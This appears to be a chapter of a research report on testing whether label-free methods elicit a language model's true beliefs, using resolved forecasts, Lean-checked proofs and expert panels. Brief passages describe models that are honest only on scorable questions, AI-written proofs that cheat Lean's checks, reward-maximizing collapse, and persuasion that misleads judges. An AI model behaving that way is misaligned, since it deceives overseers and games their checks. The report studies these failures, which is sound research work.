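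The nearest existing result is in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026). Adjusting a model's forecasts just enough to obey the rules of probability, without using any outcomes, improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Their main method improved the score by 9.3%, but they had trained it on the outcomes of earlier questions. *Future-as-Label* (2026) also trains a forecasting model on outcomes once they are known, which is ordinary supervised training with delayed labels.

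A direct test would be fairly simple:

1. Collect several hundred questions that will resolve within a few months.
2. Turn each into a claim, run the label-free method on all of them, and store its answers.
3. On the same day, store the same model's answers to a plain prompt, its predictions of what human forecasters would say, and the actual human forecasts.
4. Score all four sets of answers when the questions resolve.

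If the method beat the plain prompt, it would have elicited something useful. If it did no better than the model's predictions of human forecasts, it might be a human simulator. Beating the actual human forecasts would be the most informative result, since copying them couldn't explain it, though the model might still have succeeded by combining many people's opinions better than the crowd did.

ICM would need some adaptation because it labels claims "True" or "False" and doesn't give probabilities. Developers could use the probability the model assigns to each label given the others, but the resulting forecasts could be badly overconfident. Suppose many of the questions depend on who wins an election. Labels that all assume the same winner predict one another well, so ICM might pick a winner and label all of those questions accordingly.

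Paleka and colleagues warn that forecasting contests reward gambling on a single outcome that many questions depend on. If 20 questions all depend on an election with even odds, answering 50% to each gives a score of 0.25 whoever wins. Betting everything on one party gives an even chance of 0, a perfect score, or 1. The average of 0.5 is worse, but the winner of a large contest may well be a lucky gambler. It is unclear whether current AI forecasters gamble this way. Repeating the test from several starting dates would help expose it, because a gambler is unlikely to be lucky every time.

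Predicting the results of experiments may be the most relevant version of the test for AI safety. Developers could ask whether a change in training will reduce how often a model gives dishonest answers, record the prediction, and then run the experiment. They might have the answer within days, and there would be no betting market odds to copy. The result would still depend on how well the experiment measures dishonesty.

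### How many questions a test needs

Outcomes involve luck, so a small test can't distinguish two good forecasters. Suppose developers want to detect a difference of 0.02 between the average Brier scores of two methods. Both methods answer every question, and the developers calculate the difference between their scores question by question. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, the number of questions required is

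n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15 / 0.02]² ≈ 440

The 1.96 means two equally good methods have a 5% chance of appearing different. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.02. Detecting a difference of 0.01 would take four times as many questions.

Yuan and colleagues compare the scores question by question because most of the variation in Brier scores comes from some questions being harder than others. That variation cancels out when both methods answer the same questions. If the methods answered different questions, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, each method would need about 1,570 questions.

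A difference of 0.02 is large for a comparison with a good human forecast. The formula for the expected score implies that a forecaster who knew every true probability would beat the market by the average of (p − q)², where p is now the market's forecast. The market would have to be wrong by about 14 percentage points on a typical question for this average to reach 0.02. Dominus puts the superforecasters' advantage over the market on ForecastBench at 0.017, but this estimate is based on only 57 resolved questions, and its 95% interval runs from 0.002 to 0.035.

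Many live tests have fewer questions than the 440 in the example. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models forecast all 104 matches.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. If they come in groups of m, and score differences within a group have correlation r, the number of questions required grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)r. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and 440 questions become about 840.

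The US Senate elections of November 2026 are a good example of linked outcomes. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the forecasting company's own superforecasters with Polymarket on 16 races. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. If the Republican won there, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130, so this one race could change each score by more than the original gap of 0.015. The superforecasters had also been more confident than Polymarket about the Democrats in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, all of whom won. They may have judged each of these races well, or they may have made one good guess about the national mood that helped them in all four.

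### Questions that no event will settle

Many questions that people can't check will never resolve. There may never be an event that reveals whether an argument for an AI system's safety is sound, or whether a company should have delayed a product. A proof can settle a mathematical conjecture, but nobody knows when it will come. Developers who trust a method on such questions because it forecasts well are again assuming that its success transfers. It might not, because forecasts of news events can draw on polls, past frequencies and much public discussion, while a new research question may have none of these. A model might also recognize which of its answers people will be able to score, and be honest only about those.

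Long-term forecasts resolve too late to help with validation. FutureSearch notes that its test questions resolve within months, whereas its users want forecasts for five years or more. In Hindcast, forecasts were typically made 23 days before the market closed. A backtest can't easily cover a longer period because it needs a model whose training ended before the events, and older models are weaker. If developers ask a model in December 2026 about the state of AI in 2031, they won't learn how good the forecast was until long after they have replaced the model.

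A good score also doesn't show that the reasons behind a forecast were right. In Hindcast, models without the archive forecast the music charts well just by assuming that most songs don't reach number one, which required no knowledge of the songs. For research advice, the reasons may matter more than the forecast, since developers want to know why a training method will fail so that they can fix it.

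Advice can also change the outcome. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that a dam will fail, and its owners repair it. The dam holds, and the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81, close to the worst possible, though the warning may have been correct. The model could instead give separate probabilities of failure with and without the repair, but only the one that matches the owners' choice would resolve. With many similar dams, the owners could choose at random which to repair and compare the results, but few would leave a dam unrepaired to test a forecast.

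## Mathematics that a computer can check

Mathematics is an exception among questions that no event will settle, because a computer can check a proof or disproof once somebody finds one, even though the conjecture may have been too hard for every living mathematician. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, describes 372 results that an unreleased OpenAI model produced and OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. The next day, humans still seemed to understand almost none of the proofs, but many came with a version that a computer could check. For questions that nobody could judge beforehand, these results are about as close to trustworthy gold labels as developers can get.

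### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The results described here use one called Lean. A very short theorem in Lean looks like this:

`theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

The statement is between the colon and `:=`, and the proof comes after `:=`. Here the proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which means both sides compute to the same value. Longer proofs may have many thousands of steps, and each must follow from an axiom, a definition or an earlier theorem.

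A small program called the kernel checks the steps and, according to Lean's reference manual, does nothing else. Larger programs called tactics help to find proofs, and so can AI models, but the kernel checks whatever they produce, so a bug in a tactic can't make a false theorem pass. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, whether they understood it or whether they were honest, and anyone with the files can repeat the check.

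A cheat could still try to get around the kernel. The manual's chapter on validation recommends stricter checks for proofs that may be malicious, and Lean's developers include unreviewed AI-written proofs among these. A proof might contain `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing part, or add an axiom that assumes the conclusion. Listing the axioms behind the theorem reveals both. Code that runs while Lean builds the proof could also tamper with the computer or with the meaning of the theorem statement.

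The strictest check uses a tool called comparator. Somebody trustworthy first writes a challenge file that contains the statement without a proof. Comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation and confirms that

- the statement and every definition it uses match the challenge exactly
- all the chosen kernels accept the proof
- the proof uses only the permitted axioms.

Checking a proof with several kernels is safer than relying on one, because a bug would have to affect every kernel for comparator to accept a false theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, notes that Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind of error that can let a false theorem through. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) presented the first complete alternative to Lean 4's original checker. It ran 20–50% slower than the original and could check the whole of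 mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

People still have to trust Lean's logic, the comparator program and the isolation, but that is far less than they have to trust when a referee reads 200 pages of new mathematics. OpenAI released 722 papers in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code. By mid-November, it had retracted three because of a sign error, and Xena reports that none of the three had a Lean proof.

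### Checking a proof is different from testing a belief

When Lean accepts a proof that a model wrote, it shows that this particular proof is correct, but not that the model reports its beliefs honestly. A model could label a conjecture "False" and later write a valid proof of it. A model trained to deceive people could also write valid proofs.

Developers who have a proof of a statement no longer need to elicit a model's verdict on it, so they need elicitation for the statements nobody has proved. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model was given about 4,000 major open problems and produced no publishable result on more than 90% of them. The model may still have had accurate beliefs about many of those problems.

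To test whether a label-free method can draw out such beliefs, developers have to ask for a verdict before the proof exists. The test could work like this:

1. Collect several hundred open conjectures, write each one in Lean, and have mathematicians confirm that the formal version means what it should.
2. Ask experts how likely each conjecture is to be true, and store their answers.
3. Toss a coin for each conjecture to decide whether the method will see it or its negation. A method that labels everything "True" will then score about 50%.
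4. Run the method on a fixed model without internet access. Store its labels, along with the same model's answers to a plain prompt and its predictions of what mathematicians would say.
5. Have a separate AI system look for a proof and a disproof of every conjecture, with equal effort on each.
6. Use comparator to check what it finds, and score the stored labels on the conjectures it has settled.

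This resembles a forecasting test, except that chance doesn't affect the outcomes, because a conjecture is already true or false when the model labels it. Developers may also not have to wait long for the answers. Leech and colleagues estimate that the computation behind each of OpenAI's results cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 on average, so a laboratory with a strong enough model could produce its own gold labels.

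The system in step 5 should be different from the model under test. If one model did both jobs, it would mostly settle conjectures it understood well, and its labels would look more reliable than they are.

Lean can also improve the method itself. ICM needs rules about which labels contradict each other, and in mathematics Lean can check these rules even when nobody knows the answers. For example, the Riemann hypothesis says that all the "nontrivial" zeros of a certain function lie on one line. One of OpenAI's October papers proved a weaker claim, that none lie beyond a certain distance from that line. The hypothesis implies the weaker claim, so labelling the hypothesis "True" and the weaker claim "False" is a contradiction, and anyone could have known this before the weaker claim was proved. However, linked conjectures, like linked forecasts, make a test less informative than the same number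 of unrelated questions would.

### Conjectures on which experts were wrong

Conjectures that experts got wrong are the best way to distinguish copying from judgement, because a method that copies expert opinion fails on them. Several results from 2026 went against expert opinion.

OpenAI's October release contains an algorithm that multiplies integers faster than any previously known method. The method children learn at school takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. Murtagh (2026), in *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers*, writes that mathematicians believed for millennia that nothing was faster, until a 23-year-old student found a better method in 1960. By 2021 the best known method took about n log n steps, and David Harvey, one of its two inventors, says that experts widely believed this to be optimal. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n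 log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, writes that most of the other startling results in the release were at least believed to be true beforehand, but this one was not.

The new algorithm takes about n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, and in the first version of the paper ε was 2⁻¹⁸², which has more than 50 zeros after the decimal point. A model that labelled "n log n is optimal" as true would have been wrong by a margin no experiment could detect. Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, describes a similar case from May. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among n points in the plane, at most about n pairs can be exactly one unit apart, up to a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n. An OpenAI model disproved this by showing that the number of pairs can grow as n to the power of about 1 + 10⁻³⁸. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent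 to about 1.014.

Experts were further off on matrix multiplication, a common computer operation on tables of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n tables takes at least about n² steps, and many researchers expected that someone would eventually find a method that takes close to n². On 24 November, OpenAI proved that the correct exponent is 9/4. In a blog post the next day, Aaronson recalled that colleagues had often expressed extreme confidence in an exponent of 2, though no strong argument supported it. A model that learned from their writing might well have picked up their confidence.

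The table also includes results on which experts were divided or which had simply been open for a long time.

| Question | Earlier opinion | Answer in 2026 | Lean proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is n log n the best possible speed for multiplication? | Widely believed | No | None that Harvey knew of on 20 October |
| Is the exponent of matrix multiplication 2? | Many expected it | No, it is 9/4 | Yes, for programs without division |
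| Is the Unique Games Conjecture true? | Experts disagreed | Yes | Yes |
| Does the Fourier transform need about N log N operations? | Long open | No, about N√(log N) | Yes |
| Is every four-dimensional space that matches a sphere continuously also a smooth match? | Long open | No | Yes |

The Unique Games Conjecture implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The Fourier transform splits a signal into frequencies, and the bound in the table applies to a standard theoretical model of computation. The last row is the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which OpenAI disproved in December.

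However, these examples shouldn't become the test set, because a method that always contradicted the experts would get a perfect score if developers chose only conjectures that experts got wrong. Developers need to choose the conjectures beforehand and include many that the experts will turn out to be right about. Suppose experts gave confident answers to 200 conjectures and were right about 180. The table shows how some hypothetical methods might do.

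| Method | Right where experts were right (of 180) | Right where experts were wrong (of 20) | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies the experts | 180 | 0 | 90% |
| Always contradicts them | 0 | 20 | 10% |
| Contradicts them at random on 22% of questions | about 140 | about 4 | 72% |
| Has information of its own | 150 | 14 | 82% |

Developers want the last method, but the copier has higher overall accuracy. The last method stands out because it contradicts the experts on 70% of the conjectures they got wrong and only 17% of those they got right. A method that contradicted them at random would do so equally often in both groups, and would almost never catch 14 of the 20 errors.

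Twenty expert errors may be hard to find. Aaronson mentions only one among the October results in quantum computing, on the unitary synthesis problem. The problem is whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently if it had the right lookup table. The answer is yes, though most researchers in the area expected no. But nobody seriously doubted another result in the release, that randomness gives no extra power to computers with very little memory. If a method labels that result correctly, developers gain almost no evidence about whether it copies experts.

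### Why the model must be older than the proof

If a model was trained after October 2026, its training data may include the result that multiplication can be done faster than n log n. A correct answer may then just repeat that data. Removing the question from the prompt's examples wouldn't help, because the answer would be in the model's parameters. As with forecasts, the safe rule is to use a model released before anyone published the result.

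This rule allows a quick version of the test. Developers could take a model released in 2025, run the label-free method on the problems that OpenAI's model attempted, and use the results of October to December as gold labels. They would have to choose the problems without regard to outcome, because a list of famous surprises would give the answers away. They would also have to phrase the questions as mathematicians did before the results. Before November 2026, for example, nobody asked whether the exponent of matrix multiplication was exactly 9/4, except perhaps the few who had seen October's proof that it was at most 9/4.

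Older models are safe but may be too weak. If a model has no belief about the Unique Games Conjecture, no elicitation method can recover one, and the test will show only that the model is guessing. Newer models are more likely to have a belief but also more likely to have been trained on the answer. Developers can avoid this contamination by storing a new model's labels for problems that are still open, such as whether P equals NP, but then they have to wait for a proof.

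### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but, as its manual notes, not that the statement is the one people meant. A small mistake in writing the statement can change its meaning completely.

Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If someone writes it in Lean with natural numbers, which include zero, and forgets to require that a, b and c are positive, the statement becomes false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would correctly accept a one-line disproof of that statement, and a reader who missed the omission might conclude that the theorem is false.

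Some slips come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero in Lean, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The harmless-looking claim that (n − 1) + 1 = n is false when n is 0, because the left side equals 1.

Such slips could seriously distort a test of elicitation, because they tend to make a conjecture much easier to settle. Suppose developers write 1,000 conjectures in Lean and get 40 of them wrong. A proof-finding system might quickly settle all 40 but only about 58 (6%) of the other 960. Of the 98 conjectures with a gold label, 41% would then be misstated. The model could judge the intended version of one of these correctly and still be marked wrong. Developers should look especially closely at conjectures with suspiciously short proofs.

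*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) compares the Lean statement of the matrix multiplication result with the theorem in the original paper and documents a slight mismatch. The original paper covers programs that add, subtract, multiply and divide, while the Lean version leaves out division. This makes little difference to the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that programs can avoid division without changing it, at least over infinite number systems. But the original paper also proves that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n ≥ 2, and the Lean proof doesn't cover that. A test could use "the exponent is 9/4" as a machine-checked label, but not this lower bound for each size.

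The Poincaré result needs similar care. The ordinary conjecture is that any four-dimensional space that can be matched to the sphere continuously in both directions can also be matched to it smoothly in both directions. A continuous match can fail to be smooth. For example, the function y = x³ is smooth and reversible, but its inverse is not smooth at zero, where its tangent is vertical. Another match might still be smooth, so proving a counterexample requires ruling out every smooth match.

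*GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) compares this conjecture with the Lean version. The Lean version requires the space to be homotopy equivalent to the sphere, which sounds weaker than a continuous match in both directions. In principle, a space might satisfy the Lean condition but not the ordinary one. Michael Freedman's 1982 work rules this out in four dimensions, and the Lean code's definition of the counterexample also explicitly requires the stronger match.

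The Lean proof establishes only that at least one such counterexample exists. One of the accompanying papers shows that there are infinitely many, but GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that the Lean theorem doesn't include this result. The Lean proof also follows a different route from the lead paper, so it confirms the conclusion without checking the paper's argument. Developers can therefore use it to label the conclusion true or false, but not to tell whether a model's reasons were right.

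Short statements built from standard definitions are the easiest to trust. The statement of one October result, on the zeros of the zeta function, takes only nine lines and uses mathlib's existing definition. Leech and colleagues observe that this leaves little room for rigging. On 10 October, they wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements across the whole release matched the original problems. A month later, Xena still described such tests as not systematically done.

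Repeating a Lean check is a separate job from reading the statement. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes how the blogger Ikesan rebuilt the proof of the Fourier bound in about four hours. Ikesan also changed the exponent in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3, and the check correctly rejected the altered version. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that Go Check Yourself rebuilt a lower bound on which the matrix multiplication result depends, and that two separate checkers accepted it. These exercises confirm that the proofs fit their formal statements. Only people who understand the subject can confirm that the statements express the intended claims, but they can judge a statement that may fit on one page instead of a proof of hundreds of pages.

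### Which conjectures get settled

Developers can score a method only on conjectures that somebody has settled, and these may differ from the rest. OpenAI described 63% of its 372 problems as fully solved, or about 234 of the 4,000 attempted. If a method had labelled 90% of those 234 correctly, or 211, its accuracy on all 4,000 could be anything from 5% to 99%, depending on how it did on the remaining 3,766.

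The true figure would presumably not be near either extreme, but there is good reason to expect it to be below 90%. Conjectures that current AI systems can prove are probably also easier to judge. A model may have seen most of the ideas needed for the proof and may base its belief on them. For a conjecture that needs an entirely new theory, it may have only mathematicians' opinions to go on. Developers could check for this by sorting the settled conjectures by how much computation the proof took. If accuracy falls steadily as proofs get harder, they should expect it to be lower still on open conjectures.

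True and false conjectures may also be settled at different rates. A single counterexample disproves a claim about all numbers, but a proof has to cover every one of them. Suppose half of all conjectures are true, and the proof-finding system settles 20% of the false ones but only 5% of the true ones. Then 80% of the settled conjectures are false, and a method that labels every conjecture false scores 80%. Randomly showing the method either a conjecture or its negation doesn't prevent this if the method can recognize which is the original. Developers should therefore report accuracy on true and false conjectures separately. In OpenAI's release, 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples.

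Some conjectures may never be settled. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, has neither a proof nor a disproof from the usual axioms of mathematics, and it isn't clear what its correct label would be.

### Majority answers and verified rewards

Lean can provide rewards for training as well as labels for testing. Comparing these rewards with the ones a model can give itself helps explain why label-free training sometimes collapses.

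A common way to train without labels is to ask the model the same question several times and reward the answers that agree with the majority. If the model answers a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of nine independent answers will be right about 73% of the time, so the reward will usually favour the correct answer. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 27% of the time, and training will usually make the model worse.

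Long training poses a bigger danger. A model gets the highest possible reward if all nine answers agree, whether or not they are correct, so it can maximize its reward by giving the same answer to every question, such as "0" to every arithmetic problem. This is the majority-vote equivalent of labelling everything "True". A verified reward prevents this, because a checker that has the right answers gives "0" no credit on most problems, and Lean gives no credit for a proof that doesn't prove the statement.

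Something similar may explain the collapse that Shrivastava and colleagues saw when models kept relabelling large training sets, though they fine-tuned the models on labels rather than rewarding majority answers. When a model repeatedly relabels its training data, its errors can feed back into its training, which can't happen with gold labels.

Verified rewards also have drawbacks. If a model never finds a proof, every attempt earns zero and it has nothing to learn from, whereas a majority vote always produces a reward. Even OpenAI's model would have earned nothing on most of its 4,000 problems. A model can also exploit a badly written statement, as when it collects the full reward for the one-line disproof of Fermat. Finally, rewarding proofs doesn't directly train a model to say what it believes about a conjecture it can't prove.

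Developers could combine the two by training on majority answers and using machine-checked conjectures to watch for a collapse. They would stop training if accuracy on those conjectures began to fall. Those conjectures could then no longer serve as an independent test, so developers would need to reserve a second set for that purpose.

### From theorems to judgements

If a method beat the experts on open conjectures, that would be strong evidence that it does more than copy human opinion. Developers would still be extrapolating considerably if they trusted it on questions outside mathematics.

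A mathematical conjecture has a precise meaning even when nobody knows whether it is true, because its terms are defined. Most questions in AI safety lack such definitions. An engineer can state precisely that a program never deletes files outside its own folder, and may be able to prove it, given accurate assumptions about the computer. But nobody has a comparable definition of an honest model or of a sound argument that an AI system is safe. Two experts could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether such an argument is sound, so it is less clear what a model would believe if it "believed" the argument was sound.

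Mathematics also lacks some of the features that mislead unsupervised methods. On political statements, most methods followed political leaning instead of accuracy, but a conjecture about multiplication has none. A method could therefore do well on a thousand conjectures and still fail on a question about whether a company should release a model.

Models may also have learned more about mathematics than about questions without checkable answers. Developers can train them on huge numbers of mathematical problems whose answers can be checked, which can correct errors the models picked up from human writing. They can't do this for those other questions, so a model's beliefs about them may stay closer to what people have written. But an elicitation method could also do worse on mathematics than on other tasks. When Wen and colleagues trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, ICM did worse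 than human supervision on maths and code but better on chat and safety, so a poor result on conjectures wouldn't show that a method fails elsewhere.

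## Expert panels kept out of training

Specialists can judge some questions that no event or proof will settle. For example, experienced AI safety researchers can look for gaps in an argument that a system is safe, even though nobody can write that argument in Lean. Developers could run a label-free method on such questions and have a panel of specialists judge a random sample of its answers.

Developers have to keep the panel's judgements out of training. Otherwise, the method could learn the panel's mistakes along with its knowledge. Using the judgements to choose a prompt, a layer or a stopping point would have a similar effect. Even a panel kept out of training is not fully independent of the model, because the specialists learned from textbooks and papers that are probably in the model's pretraining text. A human simulator could therefore predict their verdicts without having seen any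 of them.

A sample can also miss rare failures. If 1% of a method's answers contain a dangerous mistake, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of including none of them.

### Sandwiching

Testing a method against experts who took no part in training is an older idea than ICM. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of the vault example, proposed an experiment called sandwiching, in which the task is too hard for the people who supervise the model but not for a group of experts. For example, people without medical training might try to get good medical advice from a model, using any technique except consulting a doctor. Doctors then judge the advice. If it is good, the technique has elicited advice that its users could not have checked themselves.

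Bowman and colleagues ran a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered exam questions from many subjects and questions about passages too long to read in the time allowed. With help from an unreliable chatbot, they did substantially better than without it, and better than the chatbot did alone. The study used the benchmarks' existing answers instead of expert judges.

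Researchers can run the same kind of test on a label-free method without supervisors. Guessing bloggers' gender was a similar task, although its gold labels came from the bloggers, not experts.

Sandwiching can validate a method only up to the experts' own level. Suppose doctors can reliably diagnose 90% of a set of cases. Their marks are weak evidence of the method's accuracy on the other 10%, which are the cases most like an uncheckable task.

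A method can also pass by reporting medical opinion when doctors can diagnose the case, but this doesn't work when no doctor understands the case, because there is no correct opinion to report.

### How often expert answers are wrong

Benchmarks written by experts give some idea of how reliable a panel would be. *GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023) contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other experts, who had or were working towards a doctorate in the same field, matched the answer key 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognized afterwards. Skilled people from other fields reached 34%, even with web access and an average of more than half an hour per question.

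The 74% shows that one qualified person will often reject an answer that another considers correct. It doesn't show how accurate the answer key is, because either the key or the expert could be wrong when they disagree.

Researchers often use GPQA Diamond, a subset of questions that the checking experts answered correctly and most non-experts did not. Selecting for expert agreement makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it also removes the questions most likely to show whether a method copies experts. The subset has also become too easy for leading models, and Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, dropped it from its main index in September.

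Errors are much more common in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be at the limit of human knowledge. According to the research group Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool. The organizers accepted only questions that AI models had failed, and experts reviewed them in two stages (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

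That filter tends to concentrate errors. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and a model correctly answers 80% of the other 950. Removing every question on which the model matches the key leaves 190 sound questions. It also leaves nearly all of the 50 flawed ones, since the model would have to make the same mistake to match the key. The share of flawed questions rises from 5% to about 21%. With a weaker model that answers only 30% of the sound questions correctly, it would rise to only about 7%.

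In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam. They accepted 668 questions as released and revised 1,143. They could not establish whether the other 689 were valid, in some cases because experts disagreed. A revision could correct the question, the answer or the worked solution, so 1,143 is not the number of wrong answers. Eight AI models scored 7–10 percentage points higher on average on the corrected exam, and 30–40 points higher on the items where the question or answer had been wrong.

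The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis reported in October 2026 that the best model scored 68% on it overall, with 78% on reasoning questions and 58% on knowledge questions. Some of the remaining failures may come from errors left in the answer key rather than mistakes by the model.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently answered wrongly on every attempt. The physicists attributed 86 of these apparent failures to a flawed question or answer key, 4 to the automatic grader and only 8 to the model. They also repaired 29 of 50 questions from a condensed-matter benchmark and discarded one. Some repairs only stated a convention that the question's author had assumed.

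Experts also make mistakes in their own specialties when they have plenty of time. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. They first concluded that GPT-6 Astra had failed several. After checking with the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and every corrected solution matched the model's answer. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

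These were calculations with a definite answer, so the experts could find their mistakes and agree on the correction. A panel judging whether a safety argument is sound would probably make more mistakes and have more trouble finding them.

### How an imperfect panel can prefer an imitator

Suppose a panel correctly answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and developers use its answers to compare two methods. One method is 95% accurate, and its errors are independent of the panel's. The other imitates the panel, giving the panel's answer nine times in ten and the opposite answer otherwise. The table shows the expected results on 1,000 questions.

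| | Accurate method | Imitator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method and panel both right | 760 | 720 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 180 |
| Only the method right | 190 | 20 |
| Only the panel right | 40 | 80 |
| Agreement with the panel | 77% | 90% |
| True accuracy | 95% | 74% |

The panel scores the imitator 13 points higher, although the imitator is 21 points less accurate. Judging more questions would only make developers more confident in the wrong ranking.

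If the panel's accuracy is p, the method's accuracy is a, and their errors are independent, they agree on a share of the questions equal to

pa + (1 − p)(1 − a) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)a

If the panel were right 80% of the time, a perfect method would agree with it only 80% of the time. The accurate method would score higher than the imitator only if the panel were more than about 94% accurate.

An agreement rate above the panel's own accuracy is therefore a warning sign. This panel is right on only 80% of the questions. If a method agrees with it on 90%, both must be wrong on at least 10% of the questions, so the method shares at least half of the panel's mistakes.

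To use this warning, developers need to know how accurate the panel is. They could mix in questions whose answers they know from a later event or a Lean proof, and see how the experts do on those. The experts may well do worse on the questions nobody can check. Developers can also estimate accuracy from the answers of several imperfect judges, but the estimates depend on how the judges' errors are related.

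A small error in p, the panel's accuracy, can greatly change the estimate of the method's accuracy. At 77% agreement, the formula puts the method's accuracy at 95% if the panel is 80% accurate, but at only 84% if the panel is 90% accurate. Without the assumption that errors are independent, the method's accuracy could be anywhere from 57% to 97%, even if the panel is known to be 80% accurate.

### Settling the disagreements

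A natural remedy is to have other experts re-examine every question on which the panel and the method disagree. In the example, they would re-examine 230 questions for the accurate method and 100 for the imitator. If these experts never make a mistake, they will side with the accurate method on 190 questions, raising its score to 96%, and with the imitator on 20, raising its score to 92%.

Adjudication ranks the methods correctly, but the imitator's score is still 18 points too high because nobody rechecked the 180 questions on which it shared the panel's mistake. Developers can correct this by also sending the adjudicators a random sample of each method's agreements with the panel. In a sample of 100, the adjudicators would find about one shared mistake for the accurate method and about 20 for the imitator.

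The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues did not include this step. On four of the six benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, they examined only questions that the model had missed on every attempt, to save the experts' time. GPT-5.6-Sol's score on that exam's physics questions rose from 47.3% of 202 questions to 78.7% of the 116 that remained. Removing 86 questions on which a model scores nothing would raise 47.3% to about 82%, so the exclusions can account for the whole rise. They were justified if those questions were flawed. But questions where the model's answer happened to match a wrong key stayed in and counted in its favour.

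That problem is probably small where the answer is a long number or formula, because two people who make unrelated mistakes will seldom reach the same wrong answer. Chandra and colleagues chose problems whose answers were hard to guess. But on a yes-or-no question, any two wrong answers are the same. Developers can therefore learn more from agreement if they ask for a specific quantity or the exact step at which an argument fails, though ICM would need some adaptation to produce such answers.

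Adjudicators should not know which answer came from the panel. Otherwise they might defer to respected colleagues, or to a model with a reputation for being right.

### Reasons, time and tools

When experts are asked for their reasons, adjudicators have something to check. Two physicists who disagree about a number can compare their calculations line by line to find where they diverge. If an answer depends on a published result, they can look it up. Zhai and colleagues used the worked solutions in Humanity's Last Exam similarly, because a solution that contradicts its own final answer shows that something is wrong.

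A label-free method, however, often gives no reasons. ICM assigns "True" or "False" based on fit with the other labels. Developers can ask the model to explain a label afterwards, but the explanation may be unrelated to how the search arrived at the label. The label may still be right if an expert finds a mistake in the explanation, and a convincing explanation can accompany a wrong label.

More time should help experts avoid slips, such as the mistakes that the GPQA experts recognized afterwards. It helps less when someone lacks the relevant knowledge, as the non-experts' 34% accuracy shows. It is also expensive. If three experts each spend a day on every answer, a test with 200 answers takes 600 working days, and a test that needs several hundred more questions to distinguish two good methods could take years of expert labour.

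AI tools could make the work much faster, but they can also make the panel less independent. Some experts who contributed to TheoPhysEval used AI to help solve their own problems. Zhai and colleagues had several AI models attempt each question eight times, and their reviewers considered the results as evidence, though human experts made the final decisions. If the experts' assistant has the same base model as the method under test, both may make the same mistake, and the panel will then confirm it. Developers should at least have the experts record an answer before using any AI tool.

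Calculators, simulations and proof checkers are safer because their results don't depend on what a language model has learned. But they are least useful for the judgements that require a human panel.

### When an argument persuades the judges

Explanations from a capable AI system may convince experts that wrong answers are right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found a similar effect in their 2024 RLHF experiments with non-specialists, who had only minutes per answer.

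AI systems have since become more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had thousands of people rate their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a person. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did. The debaters included world champions, had researched the topics in advance and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

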